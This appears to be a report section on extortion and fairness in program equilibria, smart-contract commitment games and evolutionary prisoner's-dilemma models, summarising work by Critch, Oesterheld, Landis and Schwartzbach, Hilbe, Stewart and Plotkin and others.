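Even a more trusting program can refuse the extortioner's terms, without its programmer intending it to. Critch and colleagues' CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. If there were a proof that the extortioner defects against CupodBot, CupodBot would defect, and the extortioner would then certainly defect in response. This time the axioms can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists, and CupodBot finds it if it searches far enough. Both programs then defect, although CupodBot would have earned 0.8 if its search had failed.

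### PrudentBot

FairBot and DupocBot cooperate with a program that always cooperates, although they could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take advantage of such opponents. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects.

The extortioner passes the second test. It simulates the constant defector, sees a defection and defects, and it also defects whenever it skips the simulation. The ε-grounded FairBot does worse on this test because it cooperates with a constant defector with probability ε. To let PrudentBot cooperate with FairBot, Oesterheld relaxed the test so that the opponent need only defect with at least some set probability. But the extortioner still fails the first test, for the same reason as with DupocBot, so PrudentBot defects and both players get 0.

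The second test is harder to apply to an opponent that searches for proofs. To show that DupocBot defects against a constant defector, PrudentBot must show that DupocBot's search finds nothing. Peano arithmetic can't prove this, because an inconsistent system would prove everything, including that the constant defector cooperates. PrudentBot therefore runs the second test with the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Critch and colleagues ask whether a version with limited proof length exists. Duclaux and colleagues explain that the difficulty is that a proof that a search of length *k* fails may have to be longer than *k*. Any version of PrudentBot that keeps the first test will still defect against the extortioner.

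### How much cooperation is enough?

Critch and colleagues extend DupocBot to programs that cooperate only some of the time. Their version cooperates with a target probability, say 0.9, if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with at least that probability. By the same argument as before, two such programs prove this about each other and get 1.8 each. The extortioner would cooperate with only 60% of the target probability, or 0.54 here, so this version refuses to cooperate with it at any target above zero.

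We can also lower only DupocBot's requirement, so that it cooperates fully if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least θ. This program accepts the extortioner's terms if θ is 0.6 but refuses them if θ is 0.61. When θ is 0.6, a proof that the extortioner cooperates with probability 0.6 would make the program cooperate, which would make the extortioner cooperate with that probability, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

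θ is therefore the minimum rate of cooperation needed to get the program to cooperate. Anyone who guesses it can write a program that cooperates exactly that often and earns 3 − θ, which is more than the fair payoff of 2 whenever θ is below 1. Barasz and colleagues anticipated this when they listed probabilistic reasoning among their open problems and said it would bring in "all of the complexities of bargaining games".

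### The price of refusing

Once someone has submitted an extortionate program, refusing it only reduces the refuser's payoff. DupocBot and PrudentBot get 0 and FairBot gets about 0.02, whereas complying would have earned each of them 0.8. Oesterheld proves that DupocBot, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot still cooperate with one another, so that any two of them earn 2 each, provided that ε is at most 2/3 and PrudentBot tolerates FairBot's occasional cooperation with defectors.

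Refusing can benefit a player only if it influences the person who wrote the other program, who must either have foreseen the refusal or still be able to change her program. Suppose she is certain to extort him if she expects him to comply, which leaves him with 0.8. If she expects him to refuse, she may submit a fair program, and then he gets 2. A reputation for refusing benefits him as long as the chance that she extorts him anyway is below 60%. In a series of games between which she can replace her program, refusing benefits him if she switches to a fair one before 60% of the games are over.

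A small risk of refusal is enough to deter a player from extortion. A fair program such as FairBot earns her 2 whether or not the other player would have accepted extortion, while extortion earns her 2.4 if he complies and nothing if he refuses. She therefore expects to earn more with the fair program if she thinks the chance that he will refuse is greater than one in six.

But she chooses her program without seeing his, so only her expectations about it can affect her choice. He would do best to have her expect a refusal and then submit a program that complies. Compared with refusing, complying loses him nothing if she is fair and saves him 0.8 if she extorts him. She therefore needs some reason to expect a refusal, such as a binding public commitment to use DupocBot or a record of past refusals. In the German experiment, the students who defected against extortionate programs lowered their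 own payoffs but could not influence those programs, whose strategies were fixed.

### Graded refusal

A player doesn't have to refuse every time if a one in six chance of refusal is enough to deter extortion. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed a principle for refusing only some of the time. In his example, a four-round prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 12 in total from mutual cooperation and 8 from mutual defection. The second player offers to cooperate in three rounds if the first cooperates in all four, which would give the first player 9 and the second 14. Yudkowsky argues that the first player should refuse, because otherwise anyone who can read that player's code will offer only this bargain.

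But he need not go down to 8. Under Yudkowsky's principle, a player may accept an unfair bargain if the other side also gets less than it would from a fair one. He could accept 10 for himself and 11 for the other player, since she would have had 12 from a fair bargain. She then has no incentive to invent a self-serving idea of fairness, but two players who honestly disagree about what is fair can still cooperate to some extent.

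A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested rejecting unfair demands at random. Suppose one player insists on 13 for herself and 11 for the other player. He accepts with probability 80% and otherwise falls back on mutual defection, which pays each of them 8. She then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as from a fair bargain, and he expects 10.4. A comment on *a case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* describes random rejection as the typical way to enforce fairness. Oesterheld similarly suggested to Filan that a program could stay somewhat cooperative with an opponent whose program is biased in its own favour, but punish the bias enough to make it unprofitable.

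In the donation game, the extortioner gets 2.4*q* from an opponent who cooperates with probability *q*. If he cooperates with probability just under 5/6, she expects slightly less than 2, and he still gets about 0.67. Deterring her this way leaves him with 0.13 less than full compliance would, whereas outright refusal leaves him with 0.8 less.

For a general extortion factor χ, he must keep his probability of cooperating below (1 + 3χ)/(4χ). Her payoff is then almost 2, and because she enforces the ratio, he gets almost 2/χ.

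| Extortion factor χ | His payoff if he complies | Limit on his cooperation | His payoff at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 2 |
| 2 | 1.14 | 87.5% | 1 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 83.3% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 80% | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 77.5% | 0.20 |

These limits assume that she expects every opponent to do the same. In a reply to a commenter, Yudkowsky notes that the penalty has to be steep enough that a few exploitable players don't make unfairness worthwhile. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that her opponent will comply fully, opponents who don't comply fully must cooperate with her less than 81% of the time to bring her average below 2. If she thinks the chance is one half, they must cooperate less than 67% of the time.

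### What graded refusal requires

The refuser has to know what share of his cooperation the other player's program returns. He can read this from two numbers in the simulating extortioner's code. But another program might behave the same way because of a neural network, and Cooper and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to prove anything about a neural network. His program could instead estimate the share to within about five percentage points by running hers a hundred times against a program that always cooperates. But she could write her program to recognise this test and cooperate fully in it. If he instead runs hers against his own program, which starts a hundred simulations each time it runs, the simulations may multiply without end.

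FairBot can do something similar with a single simulation if its ε is just below 2/3. An opponent then gets the full 2 only by always cooperating. With ε = 0.6, the extortioner gets 1.89 and FairBot 0.63, close to the result of graded refusal. But FairBot can't distinguish an extortioner from a constant defector, which gets 1.8 while FairBot gets −0.6. A program that could read the return rate would defect against the constant defector and lose nothing.

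Graded refusal also needs a standard of fairness. Yudkowsky assumes the players have one, and points out that utilities have no natural common scale. If we doubled all her payoffs, her preferences would stay the same, but mutual cooperation would give her 4 and him 2. In the donation game, the symmetry of the payoffs makes 2 each an obvious choice, but few real conflicts are so symmetrical. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017), which formalises Yudkowsky's idea, lets each player have their own "fair set" of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited.

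Suppose the extortioner sincerely believes that 2.4 for her and 0.8 for the other player is fair, while he thinks 2 each is fair. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed that each player should get what the *other* considers that player's fair share. She would then get 2 and he would get 0.8, which they can achieve if he cooperates 85% of the time and she cooperates 55% of the time. He gets the same 0.8 he would have got by complying, but she gains nothing by demanding more than 2.

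However, she also loses nothing by it. Another commenter objected that if she gets 2 whatever she claims, nothing stops her from claiming that he deserves almost nothing. The probability is therefore kept just under 5/6, so that she always loses something by making an unfair demand.

### How an extortioner might respond

If she submits the simulating extortioner, she gets less than 2 from a graded refuser. If she expects graded refusal, she could write a program with stricter terms that lower his payoff from partial cooperation. The variant in the previous section runs his program twice and cooperates with probability 0.6 if his program cooperates both times, and otherwise defects. Against this variant, if he cooperates with probability 5/6, she gets 2.08. To bring her below 2, he has to cooperate less than 79% of the time, which leaves him with about 0.34. If her program runs his five times,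 he has to go down to about 70% and loses 0.40, so he would do better to refuse outright. A demand program is harsher still. If he cooperated with it 5/6 of the time, he would lose 0.83 and she would get 2.5.

A careful refuser would therefore check how the extorter's program treats partial cooperation, and defect if it punishes him too heavily. Both players would then get 0, as they do when he refuses outright. Strict terms help her only if she can expect him to comply fully or not to notice how strict they are.

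She could also hide her return rate by making her code hard to analyse. This doesn't work against DupocBot, which defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because it rewards programs that make their cooperation easy to verify. But DupocBot also defects against an honest program if it can't find that proof, and both sides lose 2.

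Her most promising response is to extort selectively. Her program could read his, demand the 3-to-1 split if he would accept it, and cooperate fully if he would not. Against DupocBot, it would have to be simple enough for DupocBot to prove that it cooperates, and as Filan told Oesterheld, complicated programs are harder to prove things about. If it succeeds, she gets 2.4 from opponents who comply and 2 from those who refuse. But an opponent who refuses gets 2 instead of 0.8, so anyone who expects to meet such a program has a reason to refuse.

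## Extortion by smart contract

In a program game, each player submits a program without seeing the other's, so a player can deter extortion only through what the extortioner expects. Smart contracts let one player publish a commitment before the other chooses. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together. It can hold money and pay it out according to its code, which anyone can read. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) points out that nobody can change a contract once its owner has deployed it.

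### Commitments in a fixed order

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, represent a game as a tree of possible moves. A player who deploys a contract cuts some of her own later moves out of the tree, though she must leave herself at least one move wherever it is her turn. Choosing what to cut becomes an extra move at the start of the game. The players deploy their contracts in a fixed order, each seeing the earlier ones, and then play what is left. We find the outcome by working backwards from the end, assuming that each player picks what is best for her from that point on.

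The player who commits first doesn't know which contracts will follow, but her contract can specify a different response to each possible one. If only one player has a contract, the model reduces to a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy before the follower chooses. With two contracts, it becomes a *reverse* Stackelberg game, in which the leader commits to a rule for responding to whatever the follower does.

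*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) illustrates the power of such commitments with a two-player game. The first player has a coin and can give it to the second. Whether or not he does, she can then start a nuclear war. Without contracts, he keeps the coin because she would never carry out a threat to start the war. If she can deploy a contract that starts the war automatically unless she gets the coin, he hands it over.

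A game is *Stackelberg resilient* if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when the players can deploy contracts, whatever order they deploy them in. The coin game is not resilient. Testing for resilience is computationally intractable in general, but a fast method exists for games between two players who see each other's moves. It works backward from the end of the game, collecting the outcomes that the first player to commit can bring about. She can make the other player accept an outcome if she can threaten him with one he likes less.

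Landis and Schwartzbach also prove that a game that withstands contracts by some number of players withstands contracts by fewer. This is not obvious, because an extra player can sometimes protect the victim of a threat by committing to a move that would make the threat backfire. To do this, he has to commit before the player who makes the threat. If he commits last, everyone else's contract is already in place, and he does what is best for himself.

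### Two escrow designs

Landis and Schwartzbach tested two published contracts for selling goods between strangers. Both hold the buyer's payment until the sale is complete and give buyer and seller good reason to be honest if neither can deploy another contract.

The first design, by Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, is for digital goods. The seller publishes a fingerprint of the item, and the buyer and seller each put down a security deposit. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract compares the item with the fingerprint, and the buyer loses his deposit if they match. Suppose the price is 10, the item is worth 15 to the buyer and each deposit is 3. The buyer gains 5 from an honest sale.

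If the seller commits first, she can threaten to send a wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. The buyer gains 0 if he refuses and 2 if he complies, because he gets the item but loses his deposit. So he complies, and the design is not resilient. But the seller earns no more than in an honest sale, because she doesn't receive the lost deposit. The attack depends on Landis and Schwartzbach's assumption that players are "weakly malicious", meaning they will harm others if they lose nothing by it. In this simplified version, a deposit above 5 would make the buyer refuse. In the original design, which also lets the players submit garbage data, the attack works for any deposit.

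Schwartzbach proposed the second design in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020). A buyer who disputes a delivery must add a deposit, and the seller can either give up the payment or contest the dispute with her own deposit. If she contests it, an outside judge decides who was honest. The judge may err, but less than half the time.

This design is resilient. A seller who forced the buyer into a false dispute would risk losing if the judge erred, so she has no reason to force one. Her threat not to deliver is also weaker, because the buyer could dispute and would probably win.

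The first design fails only if both sides can deploy contracts. If only the seller has one, the buyer makes no commitment that she can respond to, and the outcome stays the same.

### Committing first in the donation game

Neither paper discusses the donation game, but we can apply the model to it. If contracts can specify only definite moves, not probabilities, as Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach assume, two contracts lead to mutual cooperation. The second player can guarantee himself 0 by defecting, so the first player can't make him cooperate while she defects, which would give him −1. The best she can do is cooperate if his contract commits him to cooperating, and defect otherwise, which gives both players 2. A single contract would change nothing, because he would defect whatever move she had committed to. The donation game is therefore resilient to one contract but not to two, and both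 players benefit from the change in outcome.

Extortion becomes possible if contracts can also use probabilities. Suppose her contract cooperates with probability *k* if his contract always cooperates, and defects against any other contract. He gets 3*k* − 1 by complying and at most 0 by refusing, so he complies if *k* is above 1/3. She then gets 3 − *k*, which approaches 8/3 as *k* falls toward 1/3.

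| *k* | Her payoff | His payoff | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.40 | 0.80 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 2.60 | 0.20 | 13 |
| 0.35 | 2.65 | 0.05 | 53 |
| 0.34 | 2.66 | 0.02 | 133 |
| Limit as *k* falls to 1/3 | 2.67 | 0 | No limit |

As χ grows, a repeated-game extortioner's payoff against full cooperation approaches the same limit, but she has trouble getting her opponent to cooperate fully. With a χ of 133, an opponent who cooperates ten percentage points more often gains only 0.002 per round, which he may never notice. He may also hold out for better terms. With smart contracts, the player who deploys second reads the terms once and chooses between 0.02 and 0, and nothing he does can change the first player's contract. Graded refusal can't help him, since it works only if she expects it before she commits. If he could commit to it before her, he would be the first player, and would earn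 more by extorting her.

This result assumes he cares only about his own payoff. If he might reject 0.02 as unfair, as many people would, she has to offer more.

Having the players move in turn solves two problems that demand programs have when submitted simultaneously. The players' demands no longer clash, because the second player sees the first player's demand before he commits. Requiring an exact text match is also no longer fragile, because her contract can specify the wording and he can copy it. If cooperation consists of paying money, her contract can pay a fraction *k* of the full amount instead of choosing at random whether to pay. This gives the same average payoffs and spares him the risk of ending up with −1.

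But the players now have a reason to compete to commit first, because the first gets nearly 2.67 and the second almost nothing. If a coin toss decided the order, each would get about 1.33 on average, less than the 2 from mutual cooperation.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard study contracts that have no such order. Each player commits to a rule for responding to the other's move, not to the other's contract, and a coordinating contract looks for a pair of moves consistent with both rules. The prisoner's dilemma allows only four rules: always cooperate, always defect, match the other player's move, or do the opposite. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium outcome only if both players match. Mutual defection is also consistent with two matching rules, but the model assumes that players judge a pair of rules by the outcome they like best.

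Unequal outcomes are possible again if players can choose how much to contribute. Gudmundsson and Hougaard prove a folk theorem like Tennenholtz's for two players, so one player could contribute 60% and the other 100%, as in extortion with χ = 3. They favour rules that do at least as well for a player as adopting whatever rule the other players share. When there are two players and each contributes more if the other does, only matching the other's contribution meets this standard. A player who contributes 60% of what a matching player does fails it, because both contributions fall to zero, as when an extortioner meets tit for tat.

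### Ransom demands against Ethereum validators

On the Ethereum blockchain, participants called validators check transactions and approve new blocks. Each deposits 32 ether, the network's currency, and loses part of it for certain violations, a penalty called slashing. Bhudia, Cartwright and colleagues, in *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators*, consider an attacker who has gained enough control over a validator to get it slashed but not to take its deposit. The attacker demands a ransom to spare the validator.

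A rational owner pays up to the expected penalty minus the cost of raising the money. If slashing would cost 1.5 ether and raising the ransom costs 0.1 ether, the owner pays at most 1.4 ether. In the model's equilibrium, the attacker demands that maximum and the owner pays it. Under the 2023 rules, the penalty was at least 1/32 of the deposit and could reach the whole deposit if a third of all validators were slashed at about the same time.

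The contract mainly makes the attacker's *promise* credible. A ransom victim normally can't be sure that paying will end the threat. In the model, the contract holds the ransom and releases it to the attacker only if the validator leaves the network without being slashed. Otherwise, the owner gets the money back.

The threat itself is less secure, because if slashing the validator costs the attacker even a little, a rational attacker has no reason to do it after the owner refuses to pay. Bhudia and colleagues argue that a reward for reporting violations could cover the cost, and that attackers also want a reputation for carrying out threats. But they acknowledge that the attacker may not be the first to report the violation and collect the reward.

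Someone extorted in the donation game gains by complying, but the validator's owner loses money either way, and pays only to lose less.

Bhudia and colleagues also consider an attacker who keeps control and returns with new demands. A rational owner who foresees this won't pay more in total than a single ransom, so each demand has to be smaller. The owner could also answer with a contract that offers less, and the two sides would then have to bargain.

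Lowering the fixed part of the penalty would reduce what attackers can demand from small operators, but the penalties also protect the network from misconduct. Operators with many validators can limit their losses by keeping the validators separate, so that one breach doesn't expose them all.

### Deposits and counter-threats

In *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts* (Financial Cryptography 2026), Hubáček and Yeo analyse extortion in a protocol meant to help two players coordinate. Both players pay a deposit into a contract, which publicly draws a pair of moves for them. It draws only from efficient outcomes, so the players can't both gain by agreeing on something else. After the game, each player reports whether the other made the assigned move, and the contract destroys a player's deposit if the opponent reports a violation.

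In the donation game, the contract could always assign mutual cooperation. Hubáček and Yeo's formula then sets each deposit at 2. A player who defects gains 1 in the game but loses 2 when the other player reports it, so both do better by cooperating.

The contract has no access to the game, so it has to rely on the players' reports. Each player therefore controls the other's deposit and could threaten to file a false report unless the other pays. Without a further contract the threat is ineffective, because the extortioner might take the money and still file the report. She can fix this by putting more of her own money than she demands into a second contract that returns it only if she does what she announced.

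But her victim can threaten her in return, because the money she locked stays locked until he either pays or refuses. He can delay his decision and demand a payment of his own, backed by locked money in the same way. If she answers with another threat, he can match that too. If he has at least as much money as she does, she runs out first and has to give in.

Hubáček and Yeo conclude that the protocol is safe from contract extortion if every outcome it can assign pays both players equally. Otherwise, the richer player can extort the other. In the donation game, the protocol is safe if the contract always assigns mutual cooperation, but not if it sometimes has one player cooperate and the other defect. A richer extortioner can get at most just under half of her own funds, or the victim's cost of going to court if that is lower.

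These results assume a single game, players with known identities and a working legal system. They also assume that the players have no money beyond their deposits and what they earn in the game. This last assumption matters most for the safety result, because the players would no longer be equal if one could bring in outside money.

Making the first threat is a disadvantage in this protocol, whereas committing first is an advantage in Landis and Schwartzbach's model. The difference seems to depend on whether the extortioner can still give in. Hubáček and Yeo's extortioner can pay a counter-demand, so her victim can gain by threatening her. If her first contract had also prevented her from paying, a counter-threat would gain him nothing, and he would again have to choose between paying her and losing his deposit.

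### Modelled attacks and live blockchains

An attack that relies on contracts responding to each other doesn't have to hurt the players it threatens. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, study users who bid for space in Ethereum's next block. Suppose there are two places and three users, who value a place at 6, 8 and 10. Ignoring Ethereum's base fee, the two highest bidders normally pay just over 6 each and gain about 2 and 4.

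The user who values a place at 10 commits first. She will bid almost nothing if the others commit to bidding even less, and will make her usual bid if they don't. If they comply, she gets a place nearly free and they have equal chances of getting the other. The user who values a place at 8 then expects to gain about 4 instead of 2, and the one who values it at 6 expects about 3 instead of 0, so both comply willingly. Whoever assembles the block receives almost nothing instead of about 12.

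Ethereum has used this kind of fee auction since 2021, but the attack on it is theoretical. Landis and Schwartzbach write in their blog post *Smart Contract Commitment Attacks* that they don't think such attacks are feasible yet. Ethereum doesn't let users make their fees depend on what a contract does, and it is very hard for a contract to find out whether another contract exists, let alone what it contains. They also argue that attacks this profitable would probably have destroyed some blockchain systems already if they were possible. But they worry that later upgrades could remove these obstacles, since a contract would only need to check whether the other player had deployed one exact piece of code.

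The ransom scheme is easier to implement because its contract only has to check whether a validator left the network without a penalty, which is public information. Bhudia and colleagues model the schemes rather than document actual cases, and discuss which version is likely to be "first seen in the wild". They reported their findings to the Ethereum Foundation, which funded further work on countermeasures.

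## Extortioners meeting each other in evolving populations

An extortioner profits only from opponents who give in. When players copy whichever strategies earn the most, a profitable extortionate strategy spreads, so extortioners meet each other more often. An extortioner never cooperates after mutual defection. Akin calls such a strategy "firm", and once two firm players defect in the same round, neither ever cooperates again. If two players use the rule (0.6, 0, 0.6, 0) and both open with cooperation, they first defect together after 3.4 more rounds on average, and both earn 0 from then on.

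Programs that read each other's code could avoid this outcome by recognising copies of themselves. Most of the evidence on whether extortion can survive in a population comes from the repeated game, where recognition is harder.

### Winning every match and dying out

A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, when almost everyone uses it, any small group using another strategy does worse. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2013) points out that no strategy with a finite extortion factor above 1 passes this test. With Press and Dyson's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, extortioners earn 1 from each other, while an unconditional cooperator earns about 1.91 from an extortioner with χ = 3. A few cooperators among many such extortioners therefore earn more than the extortioners do, and the cooperators become more common.

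Adami and Hintze simulated an equalizer that held every opponent to 2 points per round. They matched it against win-stay, lose-shift, which switches its move whenever the opponent defects. The equalizer wins every match, averaging 2.45 points per round. But equalizers also hold each other to 2 points, while players using win-stay, lose-shift earn 3 from each other.

Adami and Hintze used the replicator equations to see which strategy would spread. In these equations, a strategy's share of the population grows if it earns more than the average and shrinks if it earns less. Win-stay, lose-shift drove the equalizer to extinction even when equalizers began as 90% of the population. Simulations with 1,024 individual players and matches of limited length gave similar results.

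Mutation weakened the equalizer further. Without mutation, it could displace a forgiving strategy that cooperates 42% of the time after mutual defection. But when Adami and Hintze started populations with equalizers and let their probabilities mutate, the populations evolved into that forgiving strategy. A zero-determinant strategy needs an exact relation between its four probabilities, and most mutations break that relation.

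### Extortion as a stepping stone to cooperation

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that extortioners in the repeated donation game can help cooperation evolve even though they don't last. They simulated populations in which players imitate successful strategies and occasionally switch to a random one. When the only strategies were unconditional defection and win-stay, lose-shift, defection dominated for long periods, but adding extortioners allowed the population to escape from defection.

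Extortioners can make it possible for a cooperative strategy to spread among defectors, as the payoffs for an extortion factor of 3 show. A player using win-stay, lose-shift cooperates every other round against a constant defector and loses 0.5 per round. Against an extortioner, the same player earns 0.31. Extortioners and defectors all earn 0 from one another, so extortioners can become common by chance alone. Once they make up more than about 62% of the population, a newcomer using win-stay, lose-shift earns more than 0 on average and can spread. Extortioners earn 0.92 against each win-stay, lose-shift player, three times what that player gets, but they still lose out because win-stay, lose-shift players earn 2 from each other. Tit for tat can start the same process. In Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, extortioners were never the most common strategy.

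Extortioners can also coexist with unconditional cooperators. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund's formula gives one extortioner for every two cooperators when χ is 3. Both types then average 1.6 per round, but a constant defector who joins them earns 2, so this mixture doesn't last either.

### Small populations and separate populations

Extortion does better in very small populations, where an extortioner's advantage over her opponent matters more than her total payoff. Suppose only one player in a population of *M* is not an extortioner, and he earns *y* from each extortioner. Each extortioner earns χ*y* from him and nothing from the others, while he earns (*M* − 1)*y* in total. He therefore earns more than they do if *M* is greater than 1 + χ, which means at least five players when χ = 3. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund give the same limit for win-stay, lose-shift, which always earns more than extortioners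 in populations above that size.

In simulations where mutants could use any memory-one strategy, selection favoured extortioners only in populations of about ten or fewer, and larger populations earned higher average payoffs.

Extortioners have a better chance if they and their victims belong to separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, because then extortioners never meet one another. But once their victims cooperate unconditionally, extortioners score higher by defecting than by extorting. If they switch to defection, their victims have no reason to go on cooperating.

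Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that extortion can last if the extortioners evolve more slowly than their opponents. They simulated hosts and the symbionts living inside them, with the symbionts evolving faster. The symbionts gained at first, but the hosts then evolved extortionate strategies and took more than 90% of the surplus, which corresponds to an extortion factor above 9. Evolving slowly has the same effect here as keeping a strategy fixed. When both populations evolved at the same rate, neither could extort the other.

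### From extortion to generosity

Larger populations favour generous strategies, which lose more than their opponents whenever cooperation breaks down. Stewart and Plotkin showed this in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), using the same donation game as this report. They started 1,000 populations of 100 players with extortionate strategies and allowed mutations to other zero-determinant strategies. On average, the populations moved from extortion to generosity.

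Generosity has a limit, because a player who is too generous leaves defectors too much to gain. Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy *robust* if no mutant has a better chance of taking over than the 1/*N* it would have by luck in a population of *N*. When payoffs have only a weak effect on who imitates whom, a generous zero-determinant strategy is robust if its shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff is at most (2*N* − 1)/(*N* + 1) times its opponent's. For 100 players, the limit is 1.97 times.

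Stewart and Plotkin then allowed all memory-one strategies and followed the population through ten million successful mutations. Except when populations were very small, they spent over 100 times as long near robust generous strategies as expected by chance, and less time than expected near extortionate ones. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) also finds almost complete cooperation in large populations under strong selection, over a wide range of mutation rates, even when a cooperator gives up 95% as much as its partner gains.

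### A tournament of 204 strategies

Extortioners might do better against more varied opponents than those in these models. In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024) tested this using Press and Dyson's payoffs in a tournament of 204 strategies, many of which remember more than one round. A strategy wins a match by scoring more than its opponent, but it is ranked by its average score over all matches.

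| Strategy | Rank | Points per round | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top scorer, trained by computer | 1 | 2.94 | 23% |
| A generous zero-determinant strategy | 31 | 2.72 | 0% |
| Tit for tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 88 | 2.62 | 10% |
| Extortion with χ = 3 | 202 | 1.81 | 86% |
| Unconditional defection | 203 | 1.81 | 93% |

Extortioners with factors of 2 and 4 came 200th and 201st. All three spent between 65% and 70% of their rounds in mutual defection.

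Knight and colleagues also developed a way to detect extortion in strategies that don't follow Press and Dyson's formula. They estimate from the record of a match how often a player cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, then measure how far these frequencies are from those of the nearest extortionate strategy. By this measure, the top scorers extorted many of the weaker strategies and cooperated with the strong ones. Their designers had used machine learning to maximise their scores and had not programmed this behaviour.

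Adapting to the opponent also helped strategies survive. When Knight and colleagues applied the replicator equations to the tournament payoffs in the 2019 preprint of the study, only 39 strategies kept more than 1% of the population. These were mostly high scorers that behaved differently toward different opponents. Extortion can therefore succeed in a population as long as the extortioner doesn't use it on everyone.

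### Extortioners that recognise each other

The simplest way to extort selectively is to cooperate with other extortioners. Adami and Hintze considered players who carry a visible tag, cooperate with anyone who shares it, and use a zero-determinant strategy against everyone else. Whether such players take over the population depends on how common they already are and whether their rivals can also recognise each other.

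The table shows the share of the population that equalizers and extortioners each need in order to grow. Adami and Hintze calculated the first column for their equalizer. We calculated the second for extortioners, using the same payoffs.

| Rival strategy | Tagged equalizers need | Tagged extortioners need |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 20% | Any share |
| Cooperates with its own kind, defects against others | 69% | 50% |

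Extortioners need a smaller share than the equalizer because a defector gets only 1 point from them. The equalizer gives a defector 2 points and earns 0.75 itself.

Adami and Hintze expected the advantage of recognition to be "short-lived". Other players could imitate the tag and defect against the tagged players who cooperated with them. Tagged players would then have to agree on a new tag, which others could also imitate. If players identified each other by their moves instead, rivals could evolve longer memories and do the same, or evolve to resemble extortioners so closely that real extortioners would not extort them.

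### The payoffs for programs

The same questions arise for one-shot programs if people copy the programs that earn the most. None of the evolutionary studies above covers such programs, so we derived the results below from the payoffs in earlier sections.

The simulating extortioner cooperates 60% as often as its opponent does. If two of them meet and cooperate with probabilities *p* and *q*, then *p* = 0.6*q* and *q* = 0.6*p*. This gives *p* = 0.36*p*, so *p* and *q* are both 0. Their chain of simulations always ends with a program that defects without simulating. The program that called it then defects too, as does every earlier program in the chain. Both players therefore earn 0, as two extortioners do in the repeated game.

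A copy-recognising extortioner avoids this with one extra line:

```
CopyRecognisingExtortioner(opponent):
    if the opponent's text is identical to this one: cooperate
    otherwise: play as the simulating extortioner does,
               running the opponent on this source code
```

The table shows each row program's payoff against each column program. FairBot here is the ε-grounded version, with ε = 0.01.

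| | Simulating extortioner | Always cooperates | Always defects | FairBot | Copy-recognising extortioner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulating extortioner** | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
| **Always cooperates** | 0.8 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| **Always defects** | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 0.02 | 2 | −0.01 | 2 | 0.02 |
| **Copy-recognising extortioner** | 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.06 | 2 |

The small numbers in the table approach zero as ε shrinks. FairBot does not yield to either extortioner because it copies their low level of cooperation.

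### Plain extortioners lose their place

Unconditional cooperators can invade a population of simulating extortioners, because they earn 0.8 against extortioners, who earn 0 against each other. The cooperators spread to two thirds of the population, where both programs average 1.6. Players get the same average payoff in the game where each chooses whether to demand or to yield, if each demands one time in three.

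Constant defectors break up this mixture, as they do in the repeated game. Defectors earn 3 from each cooperator, compared with 2.4 for extortioners, and average 2 across the mixture. Once the cooperators are gone, the extortioners and defectors all earn 0.

When FairBot is rare, it gains about 2ε from each extortioner it meets and loses ε to each defector, so it can invade once chance has raised the extortioners' share above about one third. Its initial advantage is tiny but grows quickly as FairBots spread, because they earn 2 from each other. With ε = 0.01, they earn more than defectors once they exceed about 0.5% of the population, even if no extortioners are left. Extortioners can thus help cooperation evolve among programs too, although small groups of FairBots may not need them.

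### When a FairBot population becomes vulnerable

An extortioner that enters a population of FairBots earns almost nothing, while the FairBots earn 2. But unconditional cooperators also earn 2 there, so their share can drift by chance. If cooperators make up a share *c* of the population and FairBots the rest, an extortioner earns about 2.4*c*, which is more than the cooperators and FairBots earn only if *c* is above 5/6.

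Plain defectors can invade some time before extortioners can, because defectors earn 3*c*, which exceeds 2 once *c* is above 2/3. A few extortioners might still get in first by luck, but they would compete with defectors who earn more.

Stewart and Plotkin's limit on generosity also limits ε. FairBot's shortfall from 2 is always (2 + ε)/(2 − 3ε) times its opponent's. Their proof uses only this kind of fixed ratio and the fact that no program can average more than 2 against its own copies, so it applies to programs as well. If ε is below about 0.28 and selection is weak, no program has a better chance of taking over a population of 100 FairBots than luck alone would give it. This limit is stricter than the 2/3 that allows two FairBots to form a program equilibrium.

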